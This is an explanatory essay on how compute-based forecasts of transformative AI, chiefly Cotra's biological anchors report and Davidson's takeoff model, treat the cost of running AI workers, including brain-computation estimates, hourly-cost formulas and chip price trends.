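# Runtime cost assumptions in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

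## Training cost, running cost and three meanings of "affordable"

Compute-based forecasts use the amount of computation needed to build transformative AI, and the falling price of that computation, to estimate when it will arrive. Most of them define transformative AI as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she defines transformative AI more precisely as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

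Computation costs money at two stages, training a model and running it. To train a model, developers give a neural network a very large number of examples, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its next answers are slightly better. Training happens once. Anyone with a copy of the finished parameters can then run the model, paying for each hour it works. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarizes Cotra's work for lay readers and explains that a bigger network needs more computation each time it is used, including on every training example. Training costs far more than an hour of use because it amounts to a huge number of runs plus the computation for the adjustments. In another essay, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky compares this gap to the one between what Microsoft spends to develop Windows and what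 it costs one user to run it.

Some earlier forecasters focused on running cost rather than training cost. Cotra described to Filan a tradition from the 1990s, which she associates with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. These writers estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the price of computing, and expected human-level AI once a brain-sized computer cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. That put the date between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected in 2021 that they had counted the cost of running a human-level program but left out the cost of finding it. Her own report estimates the cost of finding the program and gives running cost less prominence.

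### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a single multiplication. Forecasters state training compute in FLOP because it is a total amount of computation. Keeping one AI worker going takes a continuous flow of computation, so they state that in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. Such figures are usually compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The uncertainty justifies such a coarse unit, since Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

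Comparing models with people is difficult because an operator can run the same model fast or slowly. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) therefore counts FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words of easy text per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Cotra gives the example, repeated in a visual guide to the report by the research organisation Epoch AI, of a model that uses a thousand times the FLOP/s of a brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second. This model performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does.

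The runtime requirement, F, is the FLOP/s needed for AI to do as much work as one human worker. If the model runs at human speed and does the job in as many words as a person would, F equals its FLOP per subjective second. If it must write ten drafts to get one it can use, F is about ten times higher. Published estimates of F differ by orders of magnitude, and Cotra centres hers on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

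Algorithms also improve, so a FLOP in one year can accomplish more than a FLOP in an earlier year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, usually 2020. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁶ physical FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, this equals 10²⁷ effective FLOP, the amount a developer would have needed in 2020 for the same result.

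### Two families of forecast

Cotra's report, known as Bio Anchors, is the model for forecasts that ask when someone can pay for a large enough training run. She starts with the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody can measure this, so she bases her estimates on biology. Her lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments, and her highest is the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, at about 10⁴¹. She gives most weight to estimates for a neural network of roughly brain size, which lie in between. For each later year, *Draft report on AI timelines* compares the compute required, which is the 2020 figure adjusted for algorithmic progress, with the compute a developer could buy, which is FLOP per dollar multiplied by the money available. Cotra assumes that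 the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and she caps spending on one run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The result is a median date of about 2050. The comparison does not include wages, but running cost enters through the kind of system she has in mind, a virtual worker that does remote work about as cheaply as a human.

Automation models estimate what share of human tasks AI can do as compute grows, and how that automation speeds up further AI progress. The main example is Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, with its simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson weights each cognitive task by what people earned from it in 2020. In the best-guess case in his summary for Open Philanthropy, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP is enough for AI that can do 20% of these tasks, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. At each time step in the simulation,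 the largest training run so far determines how many tasks AI can take over. That automation raises output in algorithm research, chip research and the wider economy, and the better algorithms, better chips and extra money make the next run bigger. With this feedback, going from 20% to 100% takes about five years in the best-guess case, instead of about 12. The number of running copies affects the simulation's results, since a trained model that nobody can afford to run in quantity does not speed up any research.

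### Two formulas

Two formulas turn running cost into a forecast assumption. In them, F is the runtime requirement in FLOP/s, q is the number of FLOP one dollar buys, and R is the total FLOP/s available for running AI.

Cost per human-equivalent hour = 3,600 × F / q

Number of AI workers = R / F

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so an hour of work takes 3,600 × F operations and costs 3,600 × F / q dollars. With the invented values F = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, q = 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and R = 10²¹ FLOP/s, an hour of work takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and costs $3.60. The available chips can run ten million workers (10²¹ / 10¹⁴ = 10⁷).

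If F turns out to be ten times higher, the hour costs $36 and the chips support only one million workers. The total bill for the chips is $36 million an hour in both cases, because F cancels when the hourly price is multiplied by the number of workers. A forecaster who underestimates F by a factor of 100 therefore makes the price of AI labour 100 times too low and the quantity 100 times too high, and overestimating F does the reverse.

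F and R have to refer to the same algorithms, so physical FLOP/s goes with the F of the current year and effective FLOP/s with the F of 2020. R is also smaller than the capacity of all a company's chips, since developers use many of them for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five frontier developers divide their computing capacity between research, training and inference (running trained models). Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, make the same kind of calculation with tokens (word fragments) instead of FLOP. They compare the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the tokens a human worker gets through while reading, thinking and writing, and conclude that OpenAI has the inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A similar qualification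 applies to R / F in general, because it gives the number of workers but not what they can do.

The hourly formula leaves out the cost of training. This omission hardly matters for a widely used model. A $10 billion training run adds about 11 cents per hour of work if it is spread over ten million copies running continuously for a year, but more than $1,100 if it is spread over a thousand. At least when there are many copies, training cost is therefore mainly an obstacle to building the model, while running cost determines whether anyone uses it afterwards.

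### Three conditions

"Affordable" can refer to any of three conditions in this literature, and a forecast date means something different under each.

Training affordability holds when at least one actor is able and willing to pay for the training run. Cost parity holds when running the AI for a task costs no more than paying a human to do it. Because a surgeon's time costs more than a data-entry clerk's, cost parity can hold for the surgeon's paperwork and fail for the clerk's, even if the AI does both equally well. The supply condition holds when enough chips exist to run as many AI workers as the forecaster's definition of transformative AI requires, which might be ten thousand researchers or enough to replace every office worker.

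In the older forecasts based on the brain's computing power, a model could cost no more to run than a human worker and still be unaffordable to train. In a footnote, Davidson divides a standard estimate of the brain's computing power by the output of a chip that rented for $1 an hour, and finds that one could run a human brain for about $10 an hour, less than many professionals earn. Yet Karnofsky, writing in 2021, put the cost of training a model somewhat above brain size on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars, more than the wealth of the world.

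Now suppose a developer pays for the training run, but the model needs F = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At the invented price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, it costs $360 an hour to run, so a firm that pays its bookkeepers $30 an hour will keep them. Training affordability holds, but cost parity doesn't. Davidson grants that AI could be very expensive to run when it first manages a valuable task and become cheaper later. The supply condition may still hold. If R is 10²¹ FLOP/s, the chips can run 100,000 of these AI workers, which is enough if the definition requires 50,000 AI researchers. A company that needs the work done quickly might even pay the higher price.

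AI can match human workers on cost and still be too scarce to replace most of them, which price lists don't show. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, does the work of one expert hour on tasks that current models already solve. An H100 rents for a few dollars an hour, so this work costs far less than an expert's pay. But Nvidia's installed stock at the end of 2024 came to about four million such chips, enough to do the work of eight million people at a time if none were used for training. Milkweed compares this with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. The chip count is now old and the conversion from chip-hours to expert hours is one person's rough estimate, but the result would have to be wrong by two orders of magnitude for the supply of AI work to match the human workforce.

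Whether training can be affordable while supply falls short is more contested, because there is a good argument that the machines used for a large training run can run the model afterwards. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP uses enough computation to run one copy at F = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about 320 million years. Karnofsky reaches a similar figure from Cotra's estimates: whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it.

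The argument depends on training taking far more compute than running. If 10²⁵ FLOP had been enough to train the same worker, dividing training compute by running compute would give only about 3,200 years of work, and a lab could have a model as good as any employee but be able to run very few copies of it. Davidson assumes in his simpler calculations that there is enough runtime compute, and notes that this is false when training requirements are low. So a forecaster who believes that human-level AI will take little compute to train has more reason to worry about chip supply than one who believes it will take a lot.

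The hourly formula takes q as given, but q depends on what chip owners can charge, which rises when chips are scarce. Davidson warns that once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, heavy demand for AI chips could push prices back up, though he has not analysed by how much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* reports that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. In such a shortage, employers bid up the price of the few copies available, so an AI worker that starts out cheaper than a human can end up costing about the same, without any change in the model or its chips.

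## How much computation one human-equivalent worker needs

When Cotra estimated F in 2020, no AI could do a whole human job, so nobody could measure how much computation one would need. She started instead from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. Cotra's central figure is ten times that, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

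Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a brain can do, not how few would suffice. In his analogy, if an existing bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then that many bricks are enough to cross it, but a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith also avoids calling any figure the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. Similarly, no number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge until someone explains what the comparison is for.

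### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the brain's wiring. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, called synapses. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. He puts this at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

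The calculation leaves out much of what happens in a brain. Synapses change as a person learns, and neurons also influence each other through slower chemical signals and local electric fields. Carlsmith argues that these processes, even if they matter, add little to the computation required, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, and because several models of learning fit inside the same range. Not all the experts he spoke to agreed. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues published a neural network that imitates a single neuron and needs so much computation that modelling a whole brain the same way might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and duplicate each other's work, so a program that models every one may do more computation than necessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

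He compares this range with estimates from other starting points.

| Starting point | Calculation | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | spikes per second × FLOP per spike | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10⁹ calculations per second × 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, as neural networks model it | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
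| Visual cortex | FLOP/s of an image classifier, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication between neurons | signals per second × 500 to 600 FLOP/s, the ratio in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | 20 watts ÷ minimum energy per FLOP | upper limit of about 7 × 10²¹ |

These figures depend on some very rough inputs. For the visual cortex, which processes images, Carlsmith starts with a neural network that classifies a picture in 10⁹ FLOP. People recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. He then makes two guesses, which he calls "very made-up": what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work, and how much more computation the network would need to match a person. In his middle case, the share is 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the network needs 100 times more computation, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s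 for the whole brain. The energy limit is also uncertain, because it assumes that brains do something like FLOP, and in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very little information, which is the operation that requires the energy.

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the middle of a very wide range. Carlsmith puts the chance that a brain's work requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%, which leaves room for requirements thousands or even hundreds of thousands of times his central figure. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It could run 400 workers if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40 if each needs 10¹⁶, and none if each needs 10²¹. The counts of 400 and 40 also assume that Fugaku has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which FLOP/s does not measure.

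### From the brain to a model

Cotra needed to convert the brain's FLOP/s into F, the FLOP/s of a model built with 2020 algorithms. If she had used the brain's FLOP/s directly, she would have arrived at the same number as someone using that method in 1980, even though forty years of research had reduced the computation programs need.

Cotra considered several kinds of evidence for this conversion. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions were usually two or three orders of magnitude worse on energy use, which suggests that a model would need far more computation than a brain. Comparisons between programs and animals suggest a smaller gap. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to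 call the program about as sophisticated as a bee. The language model GPT-3 uses somewhat more computation and seemed to her more sophisticated than a bee. She also lowered her estimate by about one order of magnitude because a transformative model only has to do the work people do now, while evolution shaped brains for many other things.

Cotra combined these considerations without a formula. Taken alone, Christiano's comparison would multiply the brain figure by 100 or 1,000, and the bee comparison would hardly change it. She settled on a factor of ten, which she describes as a relatively modest adjustment for how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed. This moved the centre of her distribution from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

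She also added two orders of magnitude to the distribution's standard deviation. Two orders of magnitude on either side of 10¹⁶ is a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an hour of work would cost anything from $3.60 to $36,000. A range this wide is tolerable in an estimate of training compute that already spans 22 orders of magnitude, but it is much less useful for judging whether the AI will cost less than a bookkeeper.

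### Speech, reflexes and synapses

With F fixed at 10¹⁶, Cotra asked how big such a model would be. The size matters because bigger models need more training data, and this is how F affects her training estimate. A model works in forward passes, each of which processes the input once and produces one output, such as the next word fragment. The operator chooses how many passes to run per second, so Cotra asked how many the model would need to keep pace with a person.

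Cotra concluded that 0.1 to 10 passes through the model per second would be enough, based on three comparisons that gave similar answers. According to Carlsmith, a synapse carries a spike between 0.1 and 2 times per second, so if a parameter is like a synapse, the model should use each parameter about that often. If the model works mainly with language and handles one word fragment per pass, it needs a few passes per second, since people speak about 2.5 words per second, read about four and type slightly more than one. If each pass is an action, the model needs four to ten passes per second to match human reaction times, which average about 250 milliseconds and fall to about 100 in fighter pilots.

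Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass. Multiplying by the number of passes per second gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expected researchers to keep the number of parameters down to reduce the training data needed. She therefore divided the FLOP/s figure by about 30, for a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

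This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith calculated the brain's FLOP/s from the number of synapses. His central figure works out at between 1 and 10 FLOP per synapse per second, so multiplying it by ten and then dividing by 30 gives a result near the number of synapses again. The comparisons with speech and reflexes are more independent, but they concern how often a model must run, so they would fit equally well if F were 10¹⁴ and the model were a hundred times smaller.

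### The worker and the work

The meaning of F also depends on what counts as a worker. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His simulation uses F to calculate how many such AIs the available chips can run. A commenter on the discussion page for *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* reports that, with the default settings, training an AGI takes roughly 10¹³ times as much compute as running it for a human work year of 250 eight-hour days (7.2 million seconds). With Davidson's median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, this ratio implies that F is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same order of magnitude as Cotra's figure. Only the exponent is meaningful, because the ratio is a round number.

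An AI that thinks as well as a professional will get more done in a year. A note in the *Takeoff speeds report* lists several reasons. AIs can run faster than people think, spend less time on sleep, leisure, education and retirement, and hand easy tasks to smaller models, while a person uses the same brain for everything. Developers can also copy whichever system does a job best, which a company can't do with its best employee. Davidson takes "10 billion AGIs" as the point where AI's collective cognitive abilities significantly exceed those of humanity. He says "significantly" because of these advantages, since ten billion is not many more than the number of people alive.

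Some of these advantages affect the two formulas for running cost differently. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for all 8,760, so one continuously running AI does the yearly work of about 4.4 people. This raises the number of workers a given stock of chips can replace, but it doesn't lower the price of an hour's work, because the owner of the chips also charges for nights and weekends.

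Speed affects either formula even less. A copy that runs ten times as fast uses ten times as many FLOP/s, so the same chips run a tenth as many copies and produce the same amount of work at the same price. Speed is still valuable when each step of a project depends on the one before, as in much research. A researcher running ten times as fast as a human can finish ten years of human work in one year, which ten humans working in parallel may not be able to do.

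Using smaller models for easy tasks and copying the best performer both reduce the computation needed for each piece of work, so they lower its price and raise the number of workers that the same chips can supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small models cut the average computation to a third and that copies of the best performer produce five times as much as an average employee. An AI worker that cost $360 an hour before these reductions would then do an average employee's hour of work for $24, less than the $30 a firm might pay its bookkeeper. Chips that could run 100,000 copies around the clock before the reductions would do the yearly work of about 6.6 million people, counting the longer hours. The factor of five is more plausible in research than in data entry, where the best clerk may not be much faster than the average one, so F differs between occupations even for the same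 model.

A forecaster can easily count such advantages twice. Cotra's 10¹⁶ estimates the FLOP/s needed to run something like a human mind at human speed, so it doesn't include productivity advantages. If F instead means the FLOP/s needed to produce one employee's output, it already includes them. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures output directly, in "remote human worker equivalents". If people and AIs together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 remote workers could have made without AI, their output is 1,000 equivalents. Davidson chose this unit partly because people and AIs complement each other until AI can do everything. When AI writes the code and a person decides what to build, nobody can say what share of the product belongs to the AI, so there is no clear answer to how many FLOP/s replace one programmer.

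### Whether the brain is a good guide

Some machines already do human tasks with far less computation than a brain. A person might take ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in that time, while a calculator needs a single multiplication. Language models also use less computation than the brain on many tasks. A model with a trillion parameters that does one multiplication and one addition per parameter needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each word fragment. At five fragments a second, roughly the speed of a human reader, it uses 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's central figure. Some models use only a small part of their parameters in each pass, so they need even less.

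The easy parts of a job have little influence on F. Suppose a model can do nine tenths of an employee's work at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the remaining tenth takes 10¹⁷. The average is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the easy work contributes less than 0.1% of it. A firm would probably automate the easy part and keep people for the rest, so the average matters mainly for forecasts in which AI replaces whole workers.

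The hard part can take a lot of computation because a program may have to search. A chess computer considers many positions before each move, and a language model can write out long chains of reasoning, try several approaches and check the results. If the trillion-parameter model had to produce 1,000 fragments of reasoning and discarded drafts for every fragment an employee would write, it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to keep up. That would match Cotra's runtime figure with 300 times fewer parameters than she expected. So even if 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is the right runtime figure, the model might be far smaller than a brain-sized network, and her estimate of training compute would not follow from that figure.

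Transformative AI might also not be a single model that can be compared with a brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that explains Cotra's report, Cotra thinks transformative AI may be more likely to come from many interacting systems than from one brain-sized model, much as the industrial revolution came from many technologies. She uses the single model because it makes the calculation possible. The cost of running a collection of specialised systems would depend on which ones each task required.

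Others accept the comparison with the brain but think Carlsmith's number is too high. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces his upper limit for spikes arriving at synapses from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ per second and calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" for AGI. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so if the bound is right, one card could almost run a human-level AI. A commenter accepts the lower number of spikes but objects that few synapses are active at any moment and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. A chip that computes every connection at every step performs many operations for each spike in a brain. A low count of useful operations therefore makes an AI cheap to run only if chips can skip the rest.

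Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison between brains and AI altogether. In a passage in *Moore's Law*, a collection of excerpts from Astral Codex Ten, he argues that comparing the two isn't informative because people don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGIs will use it, and that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He also points out that cars don't move by contracting leg muscles and planes don't fly by flapping their wings. Telescopes do form images in the same way as eyes, but differ from them by so many orders of magnitude that the comparison is of little use to an engineer.

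In reply to Yudkowsky's criticism, Karnofsky said that Cotra's argument does not depend on modern deep learning producing transformative AI and does not rule out new paradigms. He quoted a section of her report saying that her analysis can give a useful median even if developers take another path. This answers the charge that she had assumed today's methods would last, but a median date for when someone can train such a system gives no separate reason to think that running it would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A method that needs much less training than she expects could still produce a model that needs a lot of compute to run, or the reverse.

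Cotra offers a test of the general approach, again using animals. If the true training requirement were about ten orders of magnitude above her estimate, she argues, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as even a fruit fly, whose brain is 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it were ten orders of magnitude lower, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. The test works only if ability rises with computation in roughly the same way in animals and programs, which is much of what Yudkowsky denies. Even then, it excludes only enormous errors. An error of one order of magnitude in F would be far too small for it to detect, but would change the hourly price tenfold.

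The brain is better evidence about what will eventually be possible than about the first AI that can do a job. If Carlsmith is right, some program can do a person's cognitive work on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and researchers could in principle find it. But developers have no reason to wait for that program if a less efficient one is good enough to sell. So even if the brain estimate is correct, the first AI worker might need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a later one 10¹⁴.

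## The cost condition in the biological anchors definition

In Bio Anchors, Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the economy. An AI worker that costs $10,000 an hour would have very little effect, so running cost affects whether a system meets the definition. But she forecasts the year in which a developer can pay for the training run, and that calculation doesn't account for running cost separately.

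### How Cotra words the definition

Cotra's benchmark is an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts the figure at 20–30% and gives her definition as AI that "drives" world output to grow this fast. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, a podcast interview, Cotra spoke of AI systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration. The two wordings have different implications for cost. If AI is driving growth, many copies are already running and somebody is paying for them. AI that is only capable of causing the growth might go unused for years because it costs too much to run.

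Cotra narrows the definition to a single trained model to make a forecast. As Epoch AI summarizes it, a transformative model is one that would change the world at least as much as industrialisation did if many copies of it were running. She told Filan that she has in mind something like GPT-3, but "replicated everywhere, used everywhere". Neither description mentions money, but "used everywhere" implies a cost condition, because employers won't use a model everywhere if it costs more than the staff it would replace.

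She made the condition explicit when she asked Filan to imagine a "virtual human" who could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, "about as well and about as cheaply and quickly". "About as cheaply" is a loose form of cost parity.

Cotra calls the virtual human sufficient for a transformation "if not quite necessary". A model with gaps in its abilities might also be transformative, and so might one that costs more than an average employee but does unusually valuable research. The example therefore doesn't make cost parity a strict requirement. But her claim of sufficiency covers only a virtual human that is about as cheap as a real one. It would take a separate argument to show that an equally able one at $360 an hour would also transform the economy.

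Another of her phrases leaves unclear which year's chip prices apply. She said she wanted to estimate the cost of a model that would soon double the economy "if you dropped it into the world today". Read literally, "today" covers chip prices as well as the economy, and in 2020 a model that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have been too expensive to run for most jobs. She probably meant only the economy, since her forecast allows decades for chip prices to fall.

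Cost parity is also a lenient test for tenfold growth. If $36 of computing replaces $36 of labour, the employer saves nothing. Growth would have to come from adding AI workers faster than a society can raise and educate people, or from further falls in price. On Cotra's price trend, the AI costs a quarter of the wage five years after parity. So even if tenfold growth requires AI at that price, her definition dates it only about five years too early.

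### What Cotra calculates

Cotra told Filan that she uses the year when the training computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the year when transformative AI arrives. She said it could arrive sooner if several specialised models together had the same effect before anyone could train a single transformative one. It could arrive later if developers lacked the data or training environments. She did not list running cost among the possible delays.

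The calculation compares the training requirement with the effective compute that a developer can buy in a given year. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that three terms multiply to give the second quantity:

Affordable effective compute = dollars spent on one training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the passages where Cotra justifies her values for these terms. The table gives Cotra's 2020 assumptions.

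| Term | Starting point | Trend | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | a distribution across about 22 orders of magnitude, for 2020 algorithms | none | none |
| Spending on one run | $1 billion in 2025 | doubles about every two years | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | about 10¹⁷ in 2020 | doubles every 2.5 years | six orders of magnitude of progress |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 in 2020 | doubles every two to three years | one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |

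Cotra based her spending estimates on company finances. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could borrow several hundred billion for a promising enough project. Since a project also has to pay for salaries, data and smaller experiments, she concluded that a company might spend about $100 billion on computation for one final training run by 2040. The upper limit of 1% of GDP comes from comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

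Her price forecast is based on a list of possible improvements to chips. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, better transistors lower the price of computation by a factor of about 3 over roughly 20 years, and chips designed for deep learning lower it by about 6. Manufacturers could lower it by another factor of 8 by selling mature designs for longer and in greater numbers. Together these would make computation about 144 times cheaper, equivalent to the price halving every 2.8 years.

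Cotra started her estimate of algorithmic progress from image classifiers. In 2019 the best classifier needed 44 times less training compute than a 2012 model to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers have no target for general ability that they can optimise for as directly as a narrow benchmark.

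By 2040, for example, eight doublings since 2020 raise 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, so a budget of $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every 2.5 years, that is equivalent to about 6.6 × 10³² effective FLOP. This is enough for Cotra's smallest neural network anchor, which has a median of about 10³² FLOP, but not for the next one, at about 3 × 10³⁴. Repeating the comparison across the distribution of training requirements gives a probability for each year, which passes 50% in 2052. Cotra rounds this to 2050.

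None of this uses a wage, an hourly price or the number of running copies. The runtime requirement F affects the result only because a model that uses more computation per second also takes more computation to train.

### Why the omission might be harmless

Cotra's own figures can be used to defend leaving running cost out. One premise of this defence is that training a model takes far more computation than running it for an hour. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, an hour of work takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Cotra's median training estimates for the neural network anchors run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Even the lowest of these equals the computation used in about 280 billion hours of work. Much smaller models also have this gap. *Biological Anchors* notes that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens or hundreds of years.

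This gap alone doesn't make the AI cheap to employ. A firm compares the price of an hour with a wage, and it doesn't care what fraction of the training bill that hour represents. The defence also needs a limit on the training budget. If the same chips do both jobs at the same price, then

Cost per hour = training budget × FLOP for an hour of work / physical FLOP in the training run

With a budget of $100 billion and a wage of $36 an hour, the AI costs no more than the wage if the training run uses enough computation to run the AI for at least 2.8 billion hours. That is 10²⁹ FLOP if F is 10¹⁶. The run in the 2040 example is about 26 times larger, so an hour of the AI's work costs about $1.40. A developer can afford a run that large on a limited budget only if computation is very cheap, and everyone who runs the model benefits from the low price.

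The formula has to use physical FLOP because better training algorithms don't necessarily make a model cheaper to run. Training the same model on half the data halves the training cost but leaves F unchanged, while getting the same ability from a model half the size lowers both training and running costs. Counting only physical FLOP ignores any reduction in F, so the $1.40 estimate is conservative in this respect.

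A further premise is that users can rent chips at something like the developer's price, which may not hold when chips are scarce. Another is that the model can do a job with about as many FLOP as Cotra's central estimate implies, without needing long reasoning or many discarded drafts.

### The price of an hour

The figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar is roughly right for 2020. Hadshar quotes Cotra's estimate that training runs two to eight times larger than AlphaStar's, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, would cost $2 million to $8 million. AlphaStar's own run therefore cost about $1 million, the same figure that *Transformative AI and Compute* gives, and a dollar bought 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Rounded down to 10¹⁷, the hourly formula gives

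3,600 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹⁷ = $360

If prices halve every 2.5 years, the cost of running the model for an hour falls to $36 in 2028, after a little over eight years, and to about five cents by 2052. At 2052 prices, an hour would cost $36 if F were about 700 times Cotra's central estimate, or 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Her limit on how far prices can fall doesn't affect this result, because it is less than a hundredth of the 2052 price.

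The cost condition depends on how fast computing prices fall, and Cotra considered her price forecast the one most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She trusted it until about 2040 and much less after that. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that a halving every 2.5 years for 50 years is too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists past doubling times for FLOP/s per dollar, including 4.4 years and, for general-purpose processors, 2.32 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median answers of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a follow-up by Hadshar, cites an Epoch AI trend for the best graphics chips in which computation becomes ten times cheaper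 per decade, which means its price halves about every three years.

The table starts each of these trends from $360 in 2020 and keeps F at 10¹⁶.

| | Halving every 2.5 years (Cotra) | Every 3 years (Epoch AI trend) | Every 4.1 years (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour in 2025 | $90 | $114 | $155 |
| 2030 | $22.50 | $36 | $66 |
| 2040 | $1.41 | $3.60 | $12 |
| 2052 | $0.05 | $0.23 | $1.61 |
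| How many times larger F could be in 2052 at $36 an hour | about 700 | about 160 | about 22 |

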